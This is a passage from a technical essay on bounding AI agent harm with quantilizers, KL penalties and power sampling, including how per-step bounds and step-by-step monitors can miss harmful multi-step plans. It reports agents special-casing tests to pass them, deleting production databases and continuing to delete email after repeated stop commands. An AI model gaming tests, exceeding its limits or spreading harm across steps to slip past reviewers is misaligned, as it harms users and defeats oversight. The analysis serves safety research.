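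A different objection is that staying close to the base prevents good changes as well as bad ones. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) proposes a method that needs no reference policy. Before learning from a new experience, the agent predicts how it would behave if it did and if it didn't. It scores both predictions using its current estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

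The method needs initial data without reward hacking, so that the agent can learn what progress looks like. Its guarantee also depends on how accurate the agent's estimates are. If they are within ε of the true value, accepting an experience can lower true performance by at most 2ε compared with ignoring it. Taylor's bound requires no such accuracy, but the method of Opryshko and colleagues, which relies on a learned judge, leaves more room for improvement.

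### When the state space is unknown and vast

The obvious objection is that nobody can list a language agent's states. If the state is the text so far, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 different texts of 1,000 tokens. Kosoy's algorithm is fast relative to the number of states, but that doesn't help when there are so many. Almost every text the agent writes will also be one that no human has written.

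One response is to group texts by meaning. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026), which applies statistical physics to language models, says it isn't obvious how to define their state space. It describes how Song and colleagues use a parser to map each generated text to one of a small number of semantic states. Very different replies then count as the same move, and researchers can estimate each move's probability by counting how often it occurs. The paper applies a KL penalty to these moves rather than to the replies.

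Grouping texts into states makes estimation possible but hides differences within a group. Suppose "sent an email to a customer" is one state, and one human email in a thousand leaks private data. An agent could leak data in every email without spending any more time in that state. The bound covers only harms that depend on the state as the designer described it, so a designer who groups texts has to know something about the possible harm in advance. Penalizing moves also differs from bounding visits, because small changes at each move can still add up to a large change in where the agent ends up, as they do with actions.

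Laidlaw and colleagues estimate χ² without listing the states. They train a second network, a discriminator, to tell whether a given state and action came from the new policy or from the base. If it is trained on equal numbers of pairs from each and correctly assigns a certain pair a 90% probability of coming from the new policy, then the new policy visits that pair nine times as often as the base does. The discriminator's output therefore gives the ratio of visit frequencies, and averaging that ratio gives χ². Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy, with fresh runs of both policies each time. In the insulin environment, the estimates were close to the exact values.

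For a language agent, the discriminator could take as input a transcript or a summary of the files and accounts the agent has changed. But it learns from samples, and is least reliable about states that are rare in them. If the base enters a state one hour in a million, 10,000 sampled hours will probably contain no example, and the discriminator's estimate for that state will be extrapolated from others. Laidlaw and colleagues also limit the size of the penalty and drop the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate χ², because outliers make training unstable. This is sensible for estimating an average, but a bound on the largest ratio depends on those outliers. Liu and colleagues likewise find that accurate estimates of the visitation distribution are crucial for robustness.

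If the state is the whole record, no discriminator is needed, because the two models' token probabilities give the exact ratio for any trajectory. But computing the ratio for an outcome such as a deleted database requires summing each model's probabilities over every record that ends that way.

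## Why token settings do not select among whole answers

Most people who use a language model control it with two settings, temperature and top-p, which the software applies at every token with almost no extra computation. Both steer the model towards text to which it assigns high probability. If either had the same effect as ranking complete answers and sampling from the best fraction, a designer could bound whole messages without generating extra ones to choose from.

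### Temperature and the power distribution

A temperature of τ raises each next-token probability to the power α = 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The power distribution applies the same exponent to the probability of each complete output and rescales only once. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes equating the two as a common misconception.

To see the difference, consider a possible next token v after the text h. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of every way y in which the output could continue after it. Before rescaling, the weights of v are therefore

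temperature: (Σ p(v, y | h))^α

power distribution: Σ p(v, y | h)^α

with both sums over y. Temperature takes a power of a sum, while the power distribution takes a sum of powers. If v has a total probability of s, divided equally among N continuations, its weight under temperature is s^α. Under the power distribution it is N(s/N)^α, which is smaller by a factor of N^(α−1). For ten continuations and α = 4, that factor is 1,000.

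Suppose a model writes only two tokens. It writes "ab" with probability 0.45, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.275 each.

| Output | Base model | Power distribution, exponent 2 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| ba | 0.275 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| bb | 0.275 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The power distribution makes the most likely output, "ab", even more likely. Temperature makes "ab" less likely than it was under the base model, because b is the more likely first token (0.55 against 0.45) and temperature does not account for how b's probability then splits between two outputs.

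In a customer-service model, *a* could start a refusal that has one standard wording, and *b* could start an agreement that the model can phrase in many ways. Someone who lowers the temperature to make the model stick to its most likely reply would then get fewer refusals, even though the refusal is that reply.

In another paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) note that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for two-token outputs. For example, suppose the first token is either *a*, with probability 0.1 and one possible continuation, or *b*, with probability 0.9 and 1,000 equally likely continuations. With an exponent of 4, the power distribution starts with *a* more than 99.99% of the time, while sampling at temperature 0.25 starts with *a* about 0.015% of the time.

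The two agree exactly if the probabilities at each token don't depend on the earlier tokens, but language is seldom like that.

### A temperature has no fixed q

Could a temperature at least stand in for a quantilizer at each token? At temperature 1/α, a token with probability p becomes p^(α−1)/Σp^α times as likely, where the sum covers all possible next tokens. This ratio is largest for the most likely token, whose probability we can call p_max:

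largest ratio = p_max^(α−1)/Σp^α.

It depends on the whole next-token distribution, so the same temperature selects gently at one token and severely at the next.

| Next-token probabilities | Largest ratio at temperature 0.5 | Largest ratio at temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tokens at 0.1 each | 1 | 1 |
| One at 0.99, one at 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| One at 0.5, 500 at 0.001 each | 2.0 | 2.0 |
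| One at 0.1, 900 at 0.001 each | 9.2 | 10 |
| One at 0.01, 9,900 at 0.0001 each | 50 | 100 |

The ratio cannot exceed 1/p_max, but p_max can be very small. A designer who sets the temperature to 0.25 therefore can't say in advance which q they have chosen.

The power distribution has the same defect at the level of whole outputs. Suppose an output has 100 independent tokens, each with two options at 0.6 and 0.4. Temperature and the power distribution agree in this case. An exponent of 2 makes the most likely option at each token 1.15 times as likely, and the most likely output about 1.6 million times as likely. So sampling from the exact power distribution selects among whole outputs, but without a limit set by the designer.

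### Top-p sampling is a quantilizer for each token

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, comes much closer to Taylor's definition. The software ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their total reaches a set value such as 0.9, and samples from these in proportion to their probabilities. With a value of 0.9, this is a 0.9-quantilizer at each token with likelihood as the score, except that it keeps the full probability of the token that reaches the cutoff. If the tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, it keeps the first three, and each becomes 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely.

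With top-p set to 0.9, no token becomes more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as likely, which is a much tighter guarantee than a low temperature gives. But *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) classes top-p among the rules that act on single tokens and don't in general sample from a target over whole sequences. The per-token factors multiply, so over 1,000 tokens the worst case is (1/0.9)^1000, or about 10^46. The software usually keeps more than 0.9 of the probability, but even if it keeps 0.95 at every token, the factor is about 10^22.

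Small cuts of this kind can remove a habit completely. Suppose a human administrator asks for confirmation before 8% of file deletions, and the choice between asking and deleting depends on one token. Top-p at 0.9 keeps only "delete", which becomes 1.09 times as likely. Over 50 deletions, the human has about a 1.5% chance of never asking. The model never asks, so an event that requires all 50 deletions to go ahead without a confirmation request becomes about 65 times as likely.

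These effects also apply to best-of-n, because its bound is relative to the model that generates the drafts. If the drafts are sampled from the model at temperature 0.25, there may be no useful bound relative to the original model. A designer who trusts the original model should sample the drafts at temperature 1 with top-p switched off.

### The same comparison with a utility score

Both settings so far rank tokens by likelihood. A designer could instead rank them by how useful the finished answer is likely to be, but selecting token by token would still give a different result from selecting among whole answers.

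Suppose a base model must make a failing software test pass. Its first token begins either a repair of the program (a, probability 0.9) or a special case that satisfies only this test (b, probability 0.1). The test passes 10% of the time after a and 60% of the time after b, so the base model succeeds 0.09 + 0.06, or 15%, of the time.

With q = 0.15, a quantilizer over whole answers keeps exactly the successful ones. Suppose a quantilizer that works token by token knows exactly how likely a and b are to lead to success. It ranks b first and gives it a probability of 0.1/0.15, or two thirds, leaving one third for a. It then selects again among the continuations. After b, successes fill the top 15%, so it always succeeds. After a, only 10% of continuations succeed, so it succeeds two thirds of the time.

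| Answer | Base model | 0.15-quantilizer over whole answers | 0.15-quantilizer at each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair, test passes | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Repair, test fails | 0.81 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Special case, test passes | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Special case, test fails | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of success | 15% | 100% | 89% |
| Largest ratio to the base | 1 | 6.7 | 11 |

The per-token quantilizer does worse than selection over whole answers on both counts. It succeeds less often, and it makes a successful special case 11 times as likely instead of 6.7 times. In the earlier 100-step task, selecting at each step at least raised the score. Here it uses the same q at every token, although different tokens need different values. At the first token it favours b too strongly, since 60% of the base model's successes begin with a. After a it selects too weakly and lets failures through. Better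 predictions wouldn't help, because the predictions are already perfect.

### Writing token by token with the right look-ahead factor

A system that writes one token at a time can still sample exactly from any distribution over complete answers. The distribution determines the probability of each next token given the tokens before it, and the system samples from those probabilities.

When a quantilizer keeps exactly the successful answers, the correct next-token probabilities are those of the imitator of successes described earlier. That imitator keeps the bound here because the model writes the whole answer itself. The look-ahead factor for a token is the chance of success after the token divided by the chance before it.

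In the software example, this factor is 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, for token a and 0.60/0.15, or 4, for token b. The correct first-token probabilities are 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.6 for a and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for b. After token a, the system must keep only the successful tenth of the continuations, and after token b, only the successful 60%. On both paths, the first-token ratio multiplied by the continuation ratio is 6.7.

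A single token can thus have a ratio above 1/q without any harm to the overall bound.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derive the corresponding factor for the power distribution. The weight of the next token is its temperature weight p(v | h)^α multiplied by

ζ(v) = Σ p(y | h, v)^α,

again summed over all continuations y. If the continuation is certain, ζ is 1, and it shrinks as the possibilities multiply. In the two-token example, ζ is 1 after a and 0.5 after b. Multiplying gives 0.45² × 1 = 0.2025 for a and 0.55² × 0.5 = 0.151 for b, or 57% and 43% after rescaling, as in the table.

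Ji and colleagues illustrate the factor with a model adding 2 and 2. It starts by guessing 60% of the time and by planning 40% of the time. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time, and guessing 55%. With an exponent of 4, temperature reduces planning from 40% to 16.5%, because guessing is the more likely first step. The power distribution instead raises planning to about 55%, because the planned correct answer is the single most likely output.

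### Algorithms for sampling from the power distribution

Computing ζ exactly requires summing over every possible ending of the text. Karan and Du avoid the sum with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution whose total weight is unknown. The sampler writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature. It then picks a random position in the text, rewrites everything after that position, and either keeps the new version or goes back to the old one. After ten such attempts, it adds another block and repeats the process on the longer text.

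It accepts the new text x′ in place of the old text x with probability

min{1, [p(x′)^α · r(x | x′)]/[p(x)^α · r(x′ | x)]},

where r is the probability of proposing one text from the other. The unknown total appears above and below the line and cancels. When the proposals come from temperature 1/α, most of the rest cancels too, and what remains is a comparison of the sums Σp^α by which temperature rescaled each token. The acceptance step therefore corrects for the token-by-token rescaling. In the two-token example it always accepts a move from b to a and accepts a move from a to b half the time, which is just enough to turn temperature's 0.40 into 0.57.

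With enough attempts, the method converges to the power distribution. Karan and Du used an exponent of 4 and compared the results with ordinary sampling, low-temperature sampling, and models trained by GRPO on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH500 (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
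|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling beat a low temperature in every row without training, but a low temperature alone achieved 62% to 77% of the gain. So for accuracy on these tests, a token setting is a reasonable substitute that takes less compute, even though it samples from a different distribution.

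The sampler generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500, and several groups have since looked for something faster.

Ji and colleagues estimate ζ directly. For each of the eight most likely candidates, their method generates eight trial continuations, raises each continuation's likelihood to the power α − 1, and averages the results. They report that it runs up to about ten times as fast as the Metropolis–Hastings sampler, with similar or better accuracy.

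Azizi and colleagues' method generates 64 candidate answers in parallel at temperature 1/α. Each candidate has a weight that measures how far temperature sampling has departed from the power distribution along that text. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the method copies them and drops the others. Azizi and colleagues prove that 1/α is the best temperature for a method that doesn't look ahead, because the weight then doesn't depend on which token the model draws. The method took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 10 to 43 times for Metropolis–Hastings.

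Zhou and colleagues keep the Metropolis–Hastings sampler but change where it starts rewriting. A mathematical proof may depend on one early choice of strategy, and a random starting point usually comes too late to revise that choice. They start instead where the model's uncertainty has just jumped, which often marks a decision. On MATH500, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 67.4% to 71.9%.

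The extra work can also be done during training. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) train a model on the weighted output of the parallel sampler. On MATH500, one answer from the trained model achieved 94% of the gain that the untrained model got from 16 candidates.

### Whether the samplers reach their target

These methods are exact only with unlimited computation. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, tested the three main approaches and found that with realistic amounts of computation they don't converge to the power distribution. Each behaves like a search for high-likelihood text.

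At a high exponent, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler rarely accepts a rewrite that is less likely than the old text, so it gets stuck. Estimates of ζ fail because the likelihoods of long continuations differ by hundreds of nats, so the most likely trial determines the average. In the parallel method, a few candidates quickly come to hold most of the weight. Within 64 tokens, the number with substantial weight fell from 64 to about eight, and by the end the whole population shared only six distinct beginnings.

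If the samplers miss their target, the target may not explain their accuracy. Talwar and colleagues tried a cruder method that writes 16 drafts at a low temperature and, every 64 tokens, copies the four most likely and drops the rest. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, this method scored 70.0%, the parallel sampler 70.6%, and a low temperature alone 63.1%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the cruder method did worse than the sampler for all three models. However, simply choosing the draft with the highest average log-likelihood per token did slightly better than the sampler there.

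This contradicts the earlier papers less than it seems to. Azizi and colleagues found that their sampler beat best-of-64 in all six of their comparisons, but they chose only among finished drafts, by total likelihood. Zhou and colleagues also beat best-of-n in most comparisons with the same number of tokens. The gains over simple baselines appear to be real, but Talwar and colleagues dispute that they come from sampling the power distribution accurately.

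Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution more closely. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then had the best results of any method they tried, 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. Phi-3.5-mini did worse on MATH500 than it had with the parallel sampler, and the base version of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into answers that were far too short. Short texts have an advantage because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. At an average of 0.9 per token, a ten-token reply has a probability of about 0.35 and a particular 600-token reply about 10^(−27). An exponent of 4 widens that gap from 27 orders of magnitude to 108. Talwar and colleagues observe that the approximate samplers avoid the collapse because they don't converge.

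When a sampler misses its target distribution, the miss matters more for a bound on harm than for accuracy, because nobody can calculate the sampler's ratios to the base without knowing which distribution it draws from. The designer can still count selections, but the resulting bound can be very loose. If a 640-token answer is written in ten blocks of 64 tokens, choosing among 64 candidates at the end of each block permits a factor of up to 64^10, or about 10^18, because the factors multiply across blocks, as in other blockwise selection. That factor is also relative to a model whose temperature is already low. Picking one of 64 complete drafts written at temperature 1 permits a factor of 64.

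### Likelihood is not utility

Even a perfect sampler for the power distribution would not be a quantilizer in Taylor's sense, because it ranks answers by the base model's own likelihood instead of a separate utility score. Talwar and colleagues show that the power distribution is the ideal policy for training with a KL penalty when the reward, which plays the role of the utility score, is proportional to the answer's log-likelihood.

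Among the ten ways to cut an electricity bill, the manager's most common action has a base probability of 0.20 and ranks fifth for savings. An exponent of 4 raises that probability to 0.48 and lowers the combined probability of the three actions that save the most from 0.15 to 0.03. The overnight blackout almost disappears, which is welcome, but most of the benefit is lost too. If this fifth-ranked action does some hidden harm, the system takes it 2.4 times as often as the manager does.

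Likelihood helps only where it happens to agree with what the designer wants. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, give the exact condition. Let P be the chance that an answer from the power distribution is correct, and let δ be the average log-likelihood of its correct answers minus that of its incorrect ones. As the exponent rises, P changes at the rate

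dP/dα = P(1 − P)δ.

Raising the exponent improves accuracy if correct answers are more likely than incorrect ones on average, and reduces it if they are less likely. Suppose a model gives a correct answer half the time, in 50 equally likely wordings, and otherwise gives one wrong answer, always in the same words. Each correct text has a probability of 0.01 and the wrong one 0.5, so δ is −3.9. An exponent of 2 reduces the share of correct answers from 50% to 2%, because their probability is split among 50 wordings.

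In a test on 20 problems from MATH500, Xiao and colleagues found that the best exponent varied widely between problems. The model reached perfect accuracy on one problem at an exponent of 2, but did best on another at 16. Average accuracy was 17 percentage points lower with an exponent of 4 for every problem than with the best exponent for each. Their method adjusts the exponent for each problem based on whether the more likely answers are also the ones the model's samples agree on. Agreement is a better guide than likelihood alone, but it is still measured only from the model's own outputs.

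Ji and colleagues warn that their method relies entirely on the safety of the underlying model, and could sharpen hazardous behaviour or bias as effectively as it sharpens mathematical reasoning. It could sharpen ordinary human failings in the same way. If the people whose writing trained a model usually reply to a complaint with a polite evasion, a higher exponent will favour that reply.

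## Whether harm adds up step by step or needs a sequence

Token settings do not select among whole answers, so a designer who wants the guarantee to cover whole answers or whole tasks has to generate many attempts and discard most of them. Whether that is worth the extra computation depends mainly on whether harm adds up step by step or needs a particular combination of steps.

### Three forms of cost

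Suppose an agent edits a long technical manual, and every careless edit leaves an error that wastes an hour of some reader's time. This harm is additive. If a human editor is careless in one edit out of 20, 200 edits waste ten hours on average. A 0.1-quantilizer applied at each edit is careless at most half the time, so its 200 edits waste at most 100 hours on average. This limit is the usual ten times the human figure, and it holds provided that the quantilizer's earlier edits don't make later careless edits more likely.

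Harm can also come from a single step. An agent tidying a server might delete the customer database with one command among a hundred harmless ones.

When harm needs a sequence, no step is harmful alone. Suppose an office agent moves a reminder to next month, gives the bookkeeper the week off and turns on her automatic email reply. People do all of these things every day, but together they mean nobody files the company's tax return.

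Single-step harm behaves much like additive harm, because the chance of at least one deletion is no more than the sum of the chances at each step. Sequential harm can also be treated as additive by assigning all the harm from the unfiled return to whichever step completes the combination. But the harm assigned to that step then depends on the earlier steps, and the per-step guarantee only compares the agent with a human who takes over after those steps. State penalties cover a combination only if the state records it, since *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* also assumes that harms are independent.

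### A plan that needs ten steps

Suppose a harmful plan needs ten particular steps, and the base distribution takes each one with probability 0.1, regardless of the earlier steps. The base distribution completes the plan once in 10^10 tasks on average. A 0.1-quantilizer over trajectories completes it at most once in 10^9 tasks on average.

If a 0.1-quantilizer selects at each step and the plan's step always scores highest, the quantilizer takes that step every time, because it makes up exactly the top tenth of the base distribution. The quantilizer therefore carries out the plan in every task, even though no step is more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution.

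Requiring all ten steps to rank highest is a strong condition. If all options score the same at five of the steps, the quantilizer copies the base there and completes the plan once in 100,000 tasks. If any step of the plan falls below the top tenth, the quantilizer never completes it.

Taylor gives an example of harm that doesn't add up step by step. A trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and the base does each half the time. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as a program. The right series of ordinary trades would launch a dangerous AI, but someone who assumed additive harm would conclude that the agent was at most twice as harmful as random trading. Taylor grants that selecting each trade separately wouldn't actually produce the program, presumably because a trade's profit is unrelated to the digit it adds,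 but she points out that the per-step bound doesn't rule it out.

But a score may favour all ten steps for the same reason. Each step towards the missed tax return might clear something from a manager's calendar, and the agent's score might reward clear calendars. An agent that ranks steps by how well the whole task will turn out is more worrying, because if the harmful plan ends in a high score, every step in it ranks higher.

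How the plan's rarity is spread over its steps also matters. If a step has probability p under the base, the ratio bound limits its probability to p/q or 1, whichever is smaller. In the next table, the plan always occurs once in 10^10 tasks under the base and at most once in 10^9 under a 0.1-quantilizer over trajectories.

| Rare steps in the plan | Base probability of each | Largest chance of the plan, 0.1-quantilizer at each step |
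|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.00001 | 1 in 10^8 |
| 1 | 10^(−10) | 1 in 10^9 |

When a plan includes one step that almost nobody would take, bounding each step works as well as bounding the trajectory. A fraud that requires forging a signature may be such a plan. The dangerous plans are those made entirely of steps that people take fairly often.

### One deletion

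Suppose a human deletes the customer database by mistake with probability one in a million at each step, whatever the situation. Over a task of 100 steps, this happens about once in 10,000 tasks. A 0.1-quantilizer over trajectories deletes it in at most one in 1,000 tasks. A 0.1-quantilizer at each step deletes it with probability at most one in 100,000 per step, which is also at most one in 1,000 tasks. For this harm, selecting over trajectories gives no better guarantee than selecting at each step, and it loses most of the benefit of selection.

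But what counts as one step depends on the unit. The deletion is one tool call but several tokens. If the command has six tokens, each with base probability 0.1 in its context, its total probability is one in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer over tool calls writes it at most once in 100,000 calls, while a 0.1-quantilizer at each token could write it every time. So harm that takes one step when the unit is a tool call can take a sequence of steps when the unit is a token, which is a strong reason not to make the unit smaller than a tool call.

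### Subtasks

A designer could also select over subtasks, such as "update the customer records" or "prepare the invoice". The table gives the largest chance of each harm for a 0.1-quantilizer in a ten-step task. The plan again has ten steps, each with a base probability of 0.1, and the deletion again has a base probability of one in a million at each step.

| What the quantilizer selects | Selections | The ten-step plan | The deletion |
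|---|---|---|---|
| The trajectory | 1 | 1 in 10^9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Subtasks of five steps | 2 | 1 in 10^8 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Subtasks of two steps | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Each step | 10 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

Choosing two subtasks separately loosens the bound on the plan by only a factor of ten, and the designer only has to generate and compare half a task at a time. The guarantee covers the deletion equally well in every case.

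This works well here because the task is short and the plan's steps are close together. In a longer task with ten subtasks, the plan might need only one step from each. Every top-tenth way of doing each subtask could then include its part of the plan, and selecting over subtasks would be no safer than selecting at each step. The boundaries between subtasks should therefore fall where harm is unlikely to cross them, such as between customers who never deal with each other. If no harm crosses them and no subtask changes the starting point of the next, the usual factor of 1/q applies to the total harm.

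Taylor asked whether some condition on cost, weaker than additivity, would allow separate selection while still excluding cases like the trading program. One such condition is that harm stays within subtasks, but the designer has to know something about the harm before deciding where to divide the task.

### A reviewer who stops the sequence

Those who favour small steps can reply that a reviewer who sees the history could stop the agent partway through a harmful sequence.

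The reviewer needs time to do so. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,139 multi-turn trajectories for testing safety monitors, labels the turn in each trajectory where the first observable sign of risk appears and the turn where continuing would lead to irreversible harm. A useful intervention has to come between them. Suppose the ten-step plan becomes recognizable after step six and causes harm at step ten. A reviewer who checks after every step has four chances to stop it. If each check catches the plan half the time, independently of the others, the plan gets through in one task out of 16 on average.

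That is much less often than every time, but still far more often than the trajectory bound of once in 10^9. The four checks would match that bound only if each missed no more than about one plan in 180. This figure also assumes that the misses are independent, but a reviewer who sees nothing wrong at step seven will probably see nothing wrong at step eight.

The protection also comes entirely from the review rather than the ratio bound. In this example, a maximizer that always takes the highest-scoring step would behave exactly like the per-step quantilizer, and the same reviewer would stop it equally often.

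Review depends on conditions that the ratio bound doesn't require. The reviewer must see the whole history, including earlier sessions, and recognize when ordinary steps combine to cause harm, perhaps in a way nobody has described before. They must also stay attentive through long stretches when nothing goes wrong. When they order a stop, it has to work, and stopping halfway must not itself cause harm.

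Real incidents show how these conditions fail. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 documented failures from two public databases. In one, a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent built on the software OpenClaw began deleting a user's email in bulk and continued despite repeated commands to stop. In what appears to be the same case, discussed in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the user blamed the agent's summary of its own conversation history, which had lost her instruction to wait for approval. A reviewer who relied on that summary would have missed the instruction too.

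Review and a per-step bound may still work well together. A nine-second deletion is too fast for anyone to intervene, but a bound on each tool call limits the risk if humans rarely issue the command. The per-step bound can fail to limit a harmful sequence that takes three weeks, but reviewers have plenty of time to notice it.

### Which form real failures take

The best measurements come from document editing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 language models on long series of editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Each job was paired with one that reversed it. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into one file per category, then merge the files again. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference counted as damage. After 20 instructions, the three best models, all from early 2026, had lost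 about a quarter of the content on average.

Most of the damage came from sudden large losses rather than a little from each edit, even though average scores fell smoothly. A model would get through several rounds almost perfectly and then lose 10 to 30 points or more out of 100 in a single round. Laban and colleagues call any loss of at least 10 points in one round a critical failure, and these failures accounted for between 81% and 97% of the total damage, depending on the model. The best model had at least one in 38% of its runs. Stronger models had fewer critical failures and had them later, but were no better at avoiding small errors.

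This is evidence against many small, equal harms, but it is compatible with additive cost, since a few terms can make up most of a sum. It therefore mildly favours selecting over whole edits. Two features of the experiment limit these conclusions. Each round consists of two complete rewrites, so a "single" failure may contain thousands of token choices. The score also measures only damage to the document, so it would miss a series of faithful edits that together did harm.

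For agents that act outside a document, the evidence is mostly individual cases, and several well-known ones look like single harmful steps. In February 2026, a coding agent working for the course provider DataTalks.Club ran a command that deleted a production database and its automated snapshots. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) adds that the command relied on an out-of-date record of the company's systems. This earlier problem had made an ordinary command dangerous. A per-step bound would compare the agent with a human holding the same record, who might well have run the command too.

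Other failures are gradual. Wang and colleagues describe a vending agent that people talked into giveaways and zero prices over three weeks until the business went broke. Each giveaway cost a little, so the losses were additive, though earlier concessions may have made later ones seem normal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) is the clearest report from a developer of harm that needs a sequence. It describes steps that look acceptable on their own but lead to an outcome nobody would approve, and a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session.

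*PASTABench* claims that agent risks usually emerge over several steps rather than in one overtly harmful response. That may be right, but trajectories assembled to test monitors can't show how common each form is in real use. Incident databases can't show this either. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 events, of which 92 were failures with no attacker involved, and 87 of those did real harm. They warn that their counts are not failure rates, and their sources contain too little information about which failures were reversible to support an analysis. (Their employer sells security products for agents.) Neither their scheme nor the one Wang and colleagues use separates harm done by one step from harm done by a combination of steps.

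The public record probably also overstates the share of harm that comes from single steps. When one command deletes a database, the owner notices quickly and knows which command did it. If ten ordinary steps together cause a loss, someone has to connect them before there is an incident to report.

Whether harm needs a sequence of mistakes also depends on the system. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* points out that database systems differ greatly in what one mistaken command can do and in what users can undo. Some, for example, put deleted tables in a recycle bin, so permanent loss takes two steps, deleting the table and emptying the bin. Suppose a human makes each mistake once in 1,000 tasks, independently. Without the bin, the human loses the table once in 1,000 tasks, and a 0.1-quantilizer applied at each step loses it at most once in 100. With the bin, the human loses the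 table once in a million tasks and the quantilizer at most once in 10,000. The bin raises the maximum ratio of the quantilizer's risk to the human's from 10 to 100, but it makes the quantilizer's worst-case chance of losing the table 100 times smaller.

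## Which long behaviours count as human-plausible

The examples so far assumed human rates, such as one skipped check in two or one deletion in a million commands. For a real task, somebody has to estimate how likely a human is to behave in a particular way. The estimate depends heavily on whether the unit is a token, a message or a whole trajectory, because a word that a person might well write next can be part of a trajectory that nobody would produce.

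The probability that a human would produce one exact record is a poor test of whether that record is human-plausible. If a model gives each token in a 300-token reply a probability of one half, the whole reply has a probability of about 10^(−90). A rule against texts that a human would write less than once in a trillion attempts would therefore forbid nearly all long texts, including ones people actually wrote.

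Low probability therefore doesn't make a long behaviour implausible. The human negotiator from earlier exaggerates in half of all messages, so exaggerating in all ten has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Exaggerating in exactly messages 1, 4, 5, 7 and 10 has the same probability. But 252 patterns have five exaggerations, with a combined probability of about 25%, while only one pattern has ten.

So we have to judge classes of behaviour, and every record belongs to many classes. An email that leaks a password belongs to the common class "an email to a colleague" and the rare class "an email containing a password". A reviewer who asks whether a human might have sent it can easily pick a class too broad to reveal the problem. With the ratio bound, the designer doesn't have to choose a class, because summing the bound over the records in any class gives the same bound for that class.

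### Strings and meanings

A meaning is the set of all texts that say the same thing, so a ratio bound on texts also applies to meanings, however many wordings they have. Similarly, the KL divergence between two distributions over meanings can't exceed the divergence between the underlying distributions over texts. But neither kind of bound on meanings implies the same bound on texts. With a bound on meanings alone, a system could choose its wording freely, which matters if the wording carries a hidden message.

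Rankings are less robust than the bound. If a utility score depends only on what a text means, all its wordings get the same score, and a quantilizer keeps or discards them together unless they fall at the cutoff. A ranking by likelihood separates them, which is why the power distribution favoured one wrong answer over 50 wordings of the right one. A cutoff on likelihood has the same fault. Suppose customers ask a shop whether a ladder is safe to use in high wind. The staff say no 70% of the time, in 700 wordings with a probability of 0.1% each, and give each of the other two answers in one fixed wording.

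| Answer | Share of human replies | Probability of its most likely wording |
|---|---|---|
| No | 70% | 0.1% |
| Yes | 20% | 20% |
| I don't know | 10% | 10% |

This effect is usually called surface form competition, because the wordings of one answer compete with each other for probability. A filter that rejected every text a human had less than a 1% chance of writing would reject every wording of the right answer and accept the wrong one.

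The most likely sequence of actions can also be one that people rarely take. Suppose a human administrator makes ten checks in a random order 90% of the time and skips them all the other 10%. There are about 3.6 million possible orders, so the careless record is about 400,000 times as likely as any particular careful one. A system that searches for the single record a human is most likely to produce will therefore skip the checks.

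### How step-by-step judgement drifts

A quantilizer that selects one step at a time compares each action with what a human would do after the same history. But the agent wrote part of that history, and a language model's predictions depend on what the history indicates about who is writing.

Suppose 99% of the salespeople whose messages trained a model exaggerate in 10% of their messages, and the other 1% exaggerate in 90%. Exaggerations score higher than other messages, and a 0.5-quantilizer selects each message. The table shows what happens if every message so far has been an exaggeration.

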